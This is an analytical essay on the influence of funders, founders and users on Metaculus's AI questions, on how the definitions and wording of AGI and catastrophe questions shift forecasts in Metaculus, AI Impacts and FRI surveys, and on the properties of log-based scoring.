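| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund's first grant, $70,000 |
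| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy's contract for AI forecasts, $100,000 |
| January 2020 | Question on the first "weakly general" AI system |
| August 2020 | Question on the first general AI system |
| December 2020 | Commissioned AI tournament opens |
| July 2021 | Series on Open Philanthropy's future grants |
| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy's first platform grant, $5.5 million |
| October 2022 | Metaculus advertises jobs on its AI forecasting team |

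Metaculus carried a question about AI catastrophe six months before its earliest known grant. On 13 October 2018, Tamay asked whether a global catastrophe, if one happens, will be due to a failure of AI (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*, 2018). A follow-up on 13 January 2019 asked whether such a catastrophe would cut the human population by 95% or more (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*, 2019). The series also covered nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and nanotechnology. The first question's background text linked to an existing Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, so the site probably had questions on both of its famous AI themes, catastrophe and human-level AI, before it had any known sponsor.

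By April 2020 Tamay Besiroglu, almost certainly the same person as the user Tamay, was working on Metaculus full-time. The Long-Term Future Fund gave this as one reason for its second grant, and a major motive for its first had been to let Metaculus hire a full-time "champion". It isn't clear whose money paid his salary. But it looks as though a funder worried about catastrophe helped the platform afford a leader, and as though the person who took the job had written AI catastrophe questions before the fund's first grant.

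The two AGI questions came later. The user Anthony (2020), very probably Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher bar and dates from 23 August 2020. The $5.5 million grant cannot have prompted either question, since it came 28 months after the first and 21 months after the second.

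Both questions went up after Open Philanthropy's contract but before the tournament it paid for opened, so it would be too strong to say they came before sponsor money. Metaculus was presumably preparing the tournament at the time. No public document ties either question to the contract, whose stated subject was machine learning, with no mention of AGI. Still, Metaculus's staff and founders had just agreed to supply forecasts on AI, which gave them a new reason to think about AI questions.

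The tags on these pages can mislead. The first AGI question and the 2018 catastrophe question are both tagged "AI Progress Essay Contest", a contest that was part of the commissioned tournament. The contest offered $6,500 for the best analyses of the long-term future of AI, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*. But the catastrophe question is two years older than the tournament, so the tag can't show who commissioned it. More likely, Metaculus gathered existing questions for essay writers to draw on. If so, some of the paid effort under the commission went to AGI and catastrophe, although its own question categories included neither.

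The last unsponsored example is about the sponsor itself. In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer at Rethink Priorities, asked how much Open Philanthropy would spend on AI risk in 2025 (Charles, 2021, *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*). Related questions covered 2030, total giving, and other causes such as animal welfare, criminal justice reform and biosecurity.

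Open Philanthropy had little reason to commission Dillon's series, since it knew its own plans better than forecasters did. People who live or work on its grants had more reason to want it. Only 23 people forecast the 2025 AI question, compared with about 1,700 on Anthony's AGI question. The series is good evidence that users raise the funder's concerns without being asked, but it doesn't show that those users are independent of funders. The Long-Term Future Fund had given Rethink Priorities $68,200 the year before for research on nuclear weapons and AI arms control.

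### Rival explanations for the emphasis on AGI and risk

If sponsors caused the emphasis on AGI and catastrophe, questions on those topics should become more common after large payments, and the new ones should come mainly from staff or partner accounts. The emphasis should also follow changes in the funder's priorities. The most famous questions don't fit this pattern well, because all of them existed by the end of 2020. But their dates don't show whether sponsorship later increased the number of similar questions. The most suggestive evidence that it did is that Metaculus advertised for an AI team within months of the $5.5 million grant.

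If the founders caused the emphasis, it should date from the site's first years, and they should be prominent among the question writers. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, before Metaculus opened to the public, and he very probably wrote the first AGI question. This explanation fits the evidence, at least for AGI, but it explains the catastrophe series less well because someone else wrote that series.

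If staff explain which AI questions get asked, the questions should change abruptly when particular people join, so the times to check are Besiroglu's arrival and the start of the 2022 AI team. But sponsors pay for staff, so a change after a hire would fit both explanations. To tell them apart, one would need to find a hire who shifted the questions in a direction the funder didn't care about, or learn that Metaculus would have made the same hire without the grant.

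Users' own interests may also explain which AI questions get asked. If so, users should write most of the questions, respond to AI news, and show the same interests on sites with different funders. In a 2019 grant application to an effective altruist (EA) fund, Metaculus said its short-term aim was to serve science, technology "and (especially) EA-related communities", though the audience may have affected the wording. If the site recruited users from that movement, they would write many questions on AI risk without any instruction.

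News makes changes in the questions after 2022 especially hard to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months after Open Philanthropy's grant and a month after Metaculus advertised for its AI team. Interest in AGI would have surged on any forecasting site that winter. In a simple comparison of questions before and after May 2022, ChatGPT's effects would look like effects of the grant.

I think the evidence from the early years favours founders and users over sponsors as the main influence on which AI questions platforms asked. But the founders and users moved in the same circles as the funders, and the funders paid some of them, so the two influences were never fully separate.

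### What is missing from the questions

Critics of the emphasis on catastrophe usually say it draws attention away from working conditions for people who label data or work under automated managers, discrimination by AI systems, concentration of power in a few companies, and the possibility that AI investment will not pay off.

The best older count is in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, for which Dillon collected all 259 AI questions from Metaculus's main site and its separate AI site in July 2021. Only 41 of them, about 16%, had a date as the answer. Many of those must have been about narrower events than the arrival of AGI, so the famous questions about when AGI will arrive were a small part of the total.

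Dillon also examined 45 resolved yes-or-no questions. Forty-one were about whether some development, mostly progress on a benchmark, would happen by a deadline. The other four were about a paper on whether we live in a simulation, a bot in a tournament, a possible controversy at an OpenAI gaming event, and the membership of a Metaculus AI workshop. From this description, none of the 45 was about jobs or discrimination. Resolved questions are a biased sample, because they had short deadlines (a median of 77 days) and slow social effects rarely appear that quickly.

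Before the large grants, the most visible imbalance was between questions about technical progress and questions about everything else, rather than between catastrophe and everyday harm. Metaculus has since added a series, *AI Safety*, on "real-world near-term AI risks" and progress in reducing them, which could include some everyday harms. Nobody appears to have published a count of the site's questions by subject for the years since 2021, so claims that it now ignores labour or discrimination are guesses.

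### An audit that could settle the matter

Dillon's 259 questions are the natural baseline because he collected them ten months before the $5.5 million grant. An auditor could classify all of them, add the questions that opened between July 2021 and May 2022, and draw random samples from each later period. If the share of questions on AGI or catastrophe rose from 15% to 25% between two samples of 300, the auditor would detect the rise at the usual 5% significance level almost nine times in ten. The auditor would probably miss a rise of two or three points.

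Each question needs a subject code: technical benchmark, hardware, research output, company finances, AGI date, catastrophe or loss of control, misuse, law and policy, employment and working conditions, discrimination and surveillance, concentration of power, or commercial disappointment. Two people should code each question independently, without seeing its author or date, and report how often they agree.

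An audit of question subjects should also classify questions about AI progress separately from questions about danger. Dillon deliberately treated faster progress as less safe because he wanted to know whether forecasters were too optimistic. That was reasonable for his purpose, but it would ruin an audit of subjects, because every question about a StarCraft program would count as a question about risk.

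Authorship needs two codes. One records whether the author was a founder, staff member, partner account or ordinary user. The other records whether the author worked at the time for an organisation with money from the same funders. Dillon's own series, for example, would count as an ordinary user's work under the first code and as a product of the funders' network under the second.

The main comparison has to remove the effect of AI news. The standard method is to take the change on Metaculus and subtract the change on a similar site over the same months:

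(Metaculus after − Metaculus before) − (other site after − other site before)

If the share of AGI and catastrophe questions rose by ten percentage points on Metaculus and eight on a comparison site, only two points of the rise would need an explanation specific to Metaculus. Manifold is an obvious comparison, but it opened only months before the grant, so it has little earlier data. Comparing staff-written with user-written questions on Metaculus would avoid that problem. News would be the better explanation if the share rose in both groups, while a rise only in staff-written questions would suggest influence from staff and their funders.

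A second comparison could use questions produced by another process. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) drew 75 questions about the debate over AI risk from interviews with 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters. An auditor could measure how closely Metaculus's questions resemble this deliberately risk-focused list. The list would not be a neutral standard, because it comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy's donors also fund. The auditor would also need a contrasting list from labour economists or civil rights lawyers.

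The auditor should report every share twice, once counting each question equally and once weighting it by its number of forecasters. If a site published forty questions about employment that hardly anyone forecast and two about AGI that everyone forecast, counting questions equally would make the site look focused on employment. Dillon found that a quarter of the way through their lifetimes, AI questions had a median of 39 predictions on the main site and 12 on the separate AI site.

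This audit would cover only the questions Metaculus published. To find out whether moderators or staff rejected certain subjects, an auditor would also need the rejected drafts, with dates and reasons, which only Metaculus can supply. If users submitted few questions on discrimination, that would explain why few were published. It would be much more serious to find many well-written drafts on the subject that never opened, regardless of who was paying at the time.

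## How milestones and wording change the forecast

Metaculus's two best-known AI questions are both about when general AI will arrive, but in late October 2026 forecasters expected it in September 2027 on one question and in November 2030 on the other. Each question has close to two thousand forecasters, and many of them are probably the same people reading the same news. The dates differ mainly because the questions define general AI differently. An audit that sorted questions by subject would group these two together and miss that difference.

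### Two definitions of general AI

The earlier question (the "weak question"), very probably written by Metaculus's co-founder Anthony Aguirre, is about a "weakly general" system, and the later one (the "strong question") is about the first "general" system. Each requires one program to pass four tests. The weak question's tests should be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the strong question's tests only have to be possible for some humans.

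| Test | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass for human over two hours of text, images and audio, against judges trying to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average across a large set of exam questions in many subjects |
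| Technical skill | 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths section, working from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems, with one answer allowed for each |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Build a 1:8 scale model Ferrari with robot hands, from ordinary instructions |

Both questions also require a unified system that could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. A developer could not meet this requirement by combining four specialised programs.

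The weak question's conversation test relies on the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. But nobody runs the contest any more. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) had five forecasters when the site resolved it as ambiguous, about a month after it opened. Whoever resolves the weak question will therefore have to judge what the contest would have required.

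The longer conversation explains more of the gap between the two dates than the knowledge and programming tests, which probably explain little because written exams and code are what language models do best. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests. Fooling hostile judges for two hours is much harder. In October 2025, when the weak question's median was October 2027, forecasters on Metaculus expected an AI to pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test in May 2029.

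The strong question's median was June 2033 at the time, so the harder conversation test would explain about a year and a half of the gap and leave four years unexplained. The most likely explanation for the rest is the requirement that a robot build a model Ferrari. Yarrow Bouchard, commenting under a post by the EA Forum writer titotal, noted that Metaculus had a median of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot. These comparisons are rough, because only 175 people had forecast the Turing test question and a robot that can clean a kitchen might not be able to build a model car.

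The medians have also moved in different directions. The October 2025 figures come from a copy of Anthony's question page, and the later ones come from Metaculus's own lists.

| Date | Weak question | Strong question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

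Between October 2025 and July 2026, the weak median moved ten months later while the strong median moved eight months earlier. A journalist could have used the same site to report either that AGI was getting further away or that it was getting closer. Both dates then moved earlier, the strong one by about two years in three months.

By late October 2026, the lower quartile of the weak question's forecast was 23 September 2026. Taken literally, the forecast gave a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system already existed. The forecast can include past dates because Metaculus will backdate the answer to the first public description of the system. Some of that probability may come from old forecasts that nobody updated, but some must reflect doubt about how the judges will read the criteria, which no advance in AI will remove.

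The weak AGI forecast also fits oddly with a related one. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median was 28.1. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general system. Medians from different questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had forecast the superintelligence question. Still, the result suggests that forecasters think an AI could be superintelligent before it meets the requirements for a general system, such as building a model Ferrari.

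### Changes to the questions, and who decides the answer

Metaculus has changed both questions since they opened. It first published the weak question as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, so it once called this milestone AGI rather than weakly general AI. The early version also barred any system with ten or more SAT exams in its training data, a condition Metaculus later removed. A copy of the strong question in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* requires at least 75% in every exam subject and 90% on average. The copy that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* saved in February 2026 no longer has the 75% minimum.

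Both changes to the criteria made the milestones easier to reach, though both have innocent explanations. Outsiders can't count the SAT papers in a company's training data, and a few faulty questions in one subject could have held back an otherwise capable system. Nothing suggests that a sponsor asked for either change. But the edits left earlier forecasters with predictions on a slightly different question, which is the reason Metaculus gives for discouraging such edits.

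The rules for settling the questions also fit awkwardly with Metaculus's current guidelines, which don't let authors resolve their own questions. The early version of the weak question sends disputes to a majority vote of the author and two AI experts he picks in good faith. Manifold's copy of the strong question allows the same committee to settle the answer. Both also accept a confident, credible statement by a system's developers that it meets the criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic donate model credits to Metaculus's bot tournaments, and either could help trigger a "yes" by announcing that its model qualifies, if Metaculus found the claim credible. Nothing suggests that anyone wrote the rule with donors in mind, and the questions predate the donations.

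### What gets lost in a headline

Reports for general readers often omit the criteria. The Decoder introduced both Metaculus questions as forecasts of AGI, which it described as human-like AI. It listed some of the weak question's tests and reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year before. January 2026 has passed and the question is still open. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) says that nobody agrees on what AGI means, but it gives the strong question's median without its criteria. It opens by calling 2033 a median expert estimate, although anyone can forecast on Metaculus.

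The choice of definition matters at least as much outside Metaculus. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three sources. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score it fairly. The AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder, a system that can take over the coding at an AI company. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), uses a demanding definition of AGI. By Lee's account, the AI must beat a professional in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. LEAP's median forecast is 2050, about twenty years later than the forecast on Metaculus's strong question. That difference reflects who is forecasting as well as the wording, because LEAP, unlike Metaculus, selects its forecasters.

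People who worry about AI risk may care more about milestones that neither Metaculus question measures. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task, and neither would need robot hands. A funder who feared that AI would soon speed up its own development would get a misleadingly late date from the strong question and might find the weak question too easy to be informative. A sponsor worried about AI risk would probably have chosen different tests.

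### Tasks or occupations

The forecasts for the Metaculus questions differ because the tests differ in difficulty. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, found a much larger gap between forecasts for two milestones that should arrive at about the same time.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues. Grace's team randomly assigned respondents one of two versions of the question about human-level AI. One asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

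The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. For every occupation, it didn't reach 50% until 69 years later, in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The gap was smaller at the 10% level, which the forecast reached in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The previous year's survey also had a gap, with medians of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

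The median forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the median about five times as much.

It isn't clear which answer is closer to what the researchers believed. Those who received the occupations version had to date the automation of particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before answering, which may have made them think about practical obstacles. Those asked about "every task" may have pictured a long list of short exercises, like the benchmarks they work with. Neither version looks loaded, and a sponsor could choose either. Readers would have no way of knowing that the other wording would have led to a date in a different century.

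The wording of risk questions also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median was 5%. They asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher. Naming a specific mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

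### Percentages or odds

FRI found an even larger effect when it changed the format of the answer. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which domain experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2100. It also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI gave people from the same sample some examples of very unlikely events and asked them to answer with odds, in the form "1 in so many".

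A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* observed that the estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude, which would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Many respondents probably had no firm probability in mind and were influenced by the form, since it is hard to believe that they had become a million times more optimistic.

FRI changed both the format and the examples at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Some commenters suspected the examples. One suggested showing people either tiny percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, or fairly common events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll. If odds still produced much lower estimates, the format would be responsible. Another commenter expected the effect to persist with few or no examples, because people usually meet odds in lotteries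 and percentages in election forecasts.

An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own forecasters, because the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that a thousandfold drop among superforecasters, though smaller than a millionfold one, would still change how most people read the results. A test on experts would settle whether the effect is smaller among them.

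*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than 5%, although the two are equal. Someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" may therefore be comfortable writing 0.1% but find "1 in 1,000" too high and choose a lower probability. The review recommends giving readers both formats.

Metaculus collects yes-or-no forecasts as percentages. In October 2026, 168 people had forecast whether humans would be extinct five years after AGI, and their combined forecast was 1%. Nobody knows what they would have said if the site had asked for odds. A sponsor who favoured one format could change the reported risk without changing the question's criteria.

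### What counts as an existential catastrophe

FRI also had to decide what kind of disaster to ask about in its study of why forecasters concerned about AI disagree with sceptics about the risk. It originally wanted a definition of "existential catastrophe" close to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including through an inescapable dystopia. After interviews and several rounds of discussion, FRI couldn't find satisfactory resolution criteria for dystopia or lost potential. It settled on extinction and unrecoverable collapse, which its advisers from the concerned side thought would cover enough of what worried them.

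The definition of collapse was very strict. Starting before 2100, either world output had to stay below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the human population had to stay below one million, for at least a million years without a break. This definition excluded a case where AI killed seven billion people and the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, and one where AI systems took permanent control but left people alive and well fed.

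The sceptics' median for this outcome was 0.12%. As a check, FRI also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median for that question was 1%, about eight times higher, while the concerned group's was 32%. The sceptics gave a higher figure because they thought a disaster that civilisation could recover from was much more likely than one that it couldn't, not because they had become more worried about AI.

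FRI collected a small amount of data on whether the 60% threshold changed its main result, the ranking of the points on which the two groups disagreed, and found little difference. The change of definition therefore matters more to readers quoting the sceptics' number than to those trying to understand the disagreement.

Other questions use different thresholds. The 2019 Metaculus question on AI catastrophe used a population fall of 95%. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, the writer Richard Hanania and Metaculus's director of product test the company's new forecasting tool, Autocast, by asking whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Someone who compares the answers without checking the thresholds could mistake a change of definition for a change of opinion.

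FRI also tried to ask about AI takeover, which some of the concerned participants saw as the central danger. It asked when AI would displace humans, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. FRI admitted that the question was highly imperfect, because it would also count as displacement a future in which people had freely chosen to defer to AI advisers, an outcome some participants might welcome.

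### The slow scenario in LEAP

LEAP, FRI's expert panel, had a different problem when it surveyed views on AI progress up to the end of 2030. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality. Bouchard mainly objected that the slow scenario was already very optimistic about AI. In that scenario, AI can do relatively standard tasks in homes and factories. Robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, although they are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional help.

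Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. If that were right, the survey would have had no option for the most likely future. Respondents who expected less progress would have had to assume that the panel would pick "slow" as the nearest match, and readers could take their answers as support for everything in the "slow" description. Reading three ambitious scenarios might also raise respondents' expectations.

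Bouchard argued that the description was ambitious, citing Metaculus's mid-2032 date for a household robot and a Morgan Stanley analyst, known for optimism about robotics, who expected general-purpose household humanoids in about a decade. These forecasts are suggestive, but they are for harder targets. A robot that loads dishwashers in a few homes with human help could exist years before a reliable, general one. Bouchard's estimate of under 0.1% also seems too confident, because the scenario requires so little of the robots.

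FRI doesn't appear to have answered this criticism in the discussion, though it did respond to two others. Bouchard noticed that the report gave a plain probability of rapid progress, although the survey had asked only which of three scenarios would be the *best match*. FRI agreed to revise the report.

titotal then pursued a further error, which concerned what LEAP had actually asked. The report had stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. But the 23% was the share of panellists that the average respondent expected to choose "rapid" in 2030. That is a forecast of other people's votes.

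A simplified version of titotal's example shows why it matters. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and to report it wrongly 20% of the time when progress is slower. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then:

(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36

A forecaster who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance could still answer 36% to a question about the panel's verdict. A question about the share of panellists would need a different calculation. One superforecaster later said he had misread the question, and others may have too, since it ran to three and a half pages.

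FRI corrected the wording of its report in three places. Its researchers defended asking about the panel, saying that experts in 2030 might disagree about which scenario had come true, and a vote would give FRI something to score. They added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal noted that the panel question was only one of 18 and accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but wanted FRI to ask for people's own beliefs as well, even if nobody could score the answers.

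The demand for a scoreable question had changed what the question measured, as Metaculus's demand for clear resolution criteria also can.

### What a sponsor could do within the rules

Of these problems, misleading wording is the hardest for a sponsor to cause on the platform itself. Metaculus requires neutral language and precise criteria, and forecasters read the text closely because their scores depend on it. FRI's error about the 23% shows that a false description can get past expert review, but also that outsiders can find it when the survey text is public. Sponsors have more freedom in their own publications. A press release that announced "AGI by 2027" based on the weak question would mislead readers without breaking Metaculus's rules, which cover the questions but not what people write about them.

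A sponsor has much more room to influence the forecast when several wordings are defensible. Human-level AI can reasonably be defined by tasks or by occupations, and a Metaculus moderator would have no grounds for rejecting either definition. The same is true of questions about extinction and about the death of 60% of humanity. A sponsor could ask for the version that gives an earlier date or a higher risk to create a sense of urgency, or for the other version to create calm, and the question would still be neutral in tone and properly resolved.

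No public evidence shows that a sponsor has influenced the AGI questions in this way, and Open Philanthropy's 2019 commission contained no category for AGI. People worried about AI don't always push for frightening numbers. FRI's concerned advisers accepted a definition of catastrophe that left out some of the disasters they feared, and the sceptics' forecast was higher under the wider measure FRI tried afterwards. Publishing the answers to two or three wordings side by side, as FRI did, makes this kind of influence much easier to spot.

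The easiest way for a sponsor to keep a question from being asked is to pay for other ones. No rule requires Metaculus to balance a question about AI catastrophe with one about wages, and no rule required the LEAP survey to include a scenario slower than "slow". A question can also be asked but get little attention. In October 2026 Metaculus had a question about the American employment rate five years after AGI, and 28 people had forecast it, a sixth as many as had forecast extinction over the same period. By then the site's menu also had a Labor Hub, so jobs were no longer missing from its agenda.

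Automated forecasting could make the questions that platforms don't ask less of a problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes prediction markets and Metaculus for covering only a small sample of general-interest questions, and argues that AI forecasters can now supply good forecasts on almost anything. Autocast lets users ask an automated forecaster their own questions, so someone interested in paralegal jobs in Ohio wouldn't need a sponsor or a moderator's approval. They would still have to think of the question and define what counts as AI replacing a paralegal.

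## What neutral scoring guarantees and what it leaves open

The strongest defence of sponsored questions is that events settle the answers and a fixed formula scores the forecasts, whoever picks the questions. If Open Philanthropy had written every AI question on Metaculus, that would not have changed chip speeds or models' exam scores, and Metaculus would still have scored all forecasters by the same published formula. Anyone who shaded a forecast to please the sponsor would have expected to lose points. The defence is mostly right about forecasters' incentives, and a little algebra shows why.

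### Why honest forecasts score best

Some scoring formulas reward dishonesty. The simplest formula gives forecasters the probability they put on what happened, so 80% on the correct answer scores 0.8. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says so averages 0.72 points per roll. A forecaster who exaggerates their confidence by saying 5% averages 0.80.

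Metaculus instead builds its scores on the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a forecaster reports a probability q that an event will happen, the score is ln q if it happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster really believes the probability is p. The expected score is then:

S(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is:

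S′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)

At the highest point the slope is zero, which means p(1 − q) = q(1 − p). The pq terms cancel, leaving q = p. The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it. The curve therefore has only one peak, at the forecaster's true belief, which makes the score proper.

Here are the scores for someone who believes an event is 80% likely.

| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
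|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.526 |
| 80% | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.500 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.545 |
| 99% | −0.010 | −4.605 | −0.929 |

Reporting 99% gives the best score if the event happens, but the loss when it doesn't is so large that the forecaster does much worse on average.

A forecaster loses very little by reporting a probability close to the one they believe. If they believe 80%, reporting 82% lowers their expected score by about 0.0013, roughly a thirtieth of the penalty for reporting 90%. A forecaster who hoped for a job with the sponsor could therefore shift a forecast a point or two toward the answer the sponsor prefers, with almost no loss in score. But the community prediction is a median, so many forecasters would have to shift the same way to move it.

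The algebra also assumes that forecasters will be alive to receive their scores. If humans go extinct, nobody is left to lose points on an extinction question, so forecasters get the best score they can collect by reporting 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus allows. This incentive pushes forecasts down, whereas a sponsor trying to spread alarm would want them higher. The 0.1% minimum pushes forecasts up, though, because someone who thinks the risk is one in a million can't enter a probability that low.

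Other formulas are proper too. The most common alternative is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it 1% and someone who gave it 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The log score doesn't favour any answer, but Metaculus says it chose this formula partly because of the difference in how the two treat rare events. One of its main goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences, and it thinks log scores suit that better.

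### Baseline and Peer scores

Log scores on yes-or-no questions are never above zero, which many users found confusing, so Metaculus publishes two rescaled versions. The Baseline score compares a forecast with ignorance. On a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is now the probability given to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast always earns 0, and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. The forecaster in the table who reports 80% gets either +68 or −132, with an expected score of +28. Reporting 90% instead lowers the expected score to +21.

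For a question about a number or a date, the Baseline score represents ignorance as a flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. The question writer sets that range and so influences how easy it is to score well. Suppose everyone knows that a benchmark result will fall between 40 and 60. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over those values assigns them five times the density that a flat forecast would if the range is 0 to 100, and twenty times if it is 0 to 400, so the same knowledge produces a higher Baseline score when the range is wider.

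The Peer score removes this effect by comparing forecasters with each other. It is the average difference between one person's log score and everybody else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If three people assign probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40% to something that happens, their Peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. The scores on any question add up to zero.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains why this kind of comparison is needed. Someone who correctly predicts every sunrise has a perfect record but has shown no skill, so a record is informative only when compared with those of others who faced the same questions. By this measure, the community prediction does very well. It averages a Peer score of 14.8, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a 2026 report on its contests between bots and people. It has also placed in the top ten of the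 site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016.

Peer scores can't reveal an error that everyone shares. If all forecasters expect a benchmark score of about 50% and the result is 85%, their Peer scores still add up to zero, and someone still wins the prize. A sponsor who wants to know whether forecasters as a group are too cautious about AI needs a different measure.

### Decisions the formula leaves to people

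When a question's criteria don't fit what happens, Metaculus annuls the question and scores nobody on it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, compared with about 4% for their own company's automated system. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions, or 9%. Vague questions are presumably the most likely to be annulled, so subjects that are hard to define may make up a smaller share of the questions scored than of the questions asked.

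Metaculus staff also make choices that affect tournament prizes. A forecaster's total is the sum of their Peer scores, each multiplied by a weight that is usually 1. Metaculus typically changes the weight for questions closely tied to others in the same tournament. A forecaster's share of the prize money depends on the square of their total, which rewards risk. A forecaster who is sure to finish with 100 points has a square of 10,000. One with even odds of finishing with 0 or 200 has the same average total but an average square of 20,000.

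Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. An AI tournament can easily have too few, because one strong new model may settle a dozen benchmark questions in the same direction. A sponsor who asks for a small tournament on a narrow subject could therefore weaken forecasters' incentive to be honest without changing the scoring formula. The weights reduce the problem, but someone has to judge which questions are related.

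### Forecasts too distant to check

Many of the AI questions that matter most to sponsors won't resolve for decades. In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (March 2023), Vasco Grilo analysed 199 AI questions on Metaculus and found that the average time from publication to resolution was 30 years. Across all subjects on the site, only eight questions could be scored on forecasts from five years before they resolved. Grilo concluded that it was hard to know how reliable the site's long-range forecasts were.

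A fixed scoring formula can't correct mistakes that nobody will discover until 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts that forecasters can't be calibrated on AGI directly, and proposes tracking their accuracy on intermediate questions that do resolve. That is sensible, but someone has to choose the intermediate questions, and forecasters who predict next year's test scores well may not predict the date of AGI well. The recent contests between bots and people don't test this, because their questions resolved within about five months.

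Questions with distant deadlines can also distort the record while they are still open. A question on whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve as yes at any time but as no only in 2040. If 100 such questions each have a correct forecast of 20%, and five of the events have happened by 2026, then the only resolved questions are those five, which all resolved as yes, and the forecasts look far too low even though they were correct.

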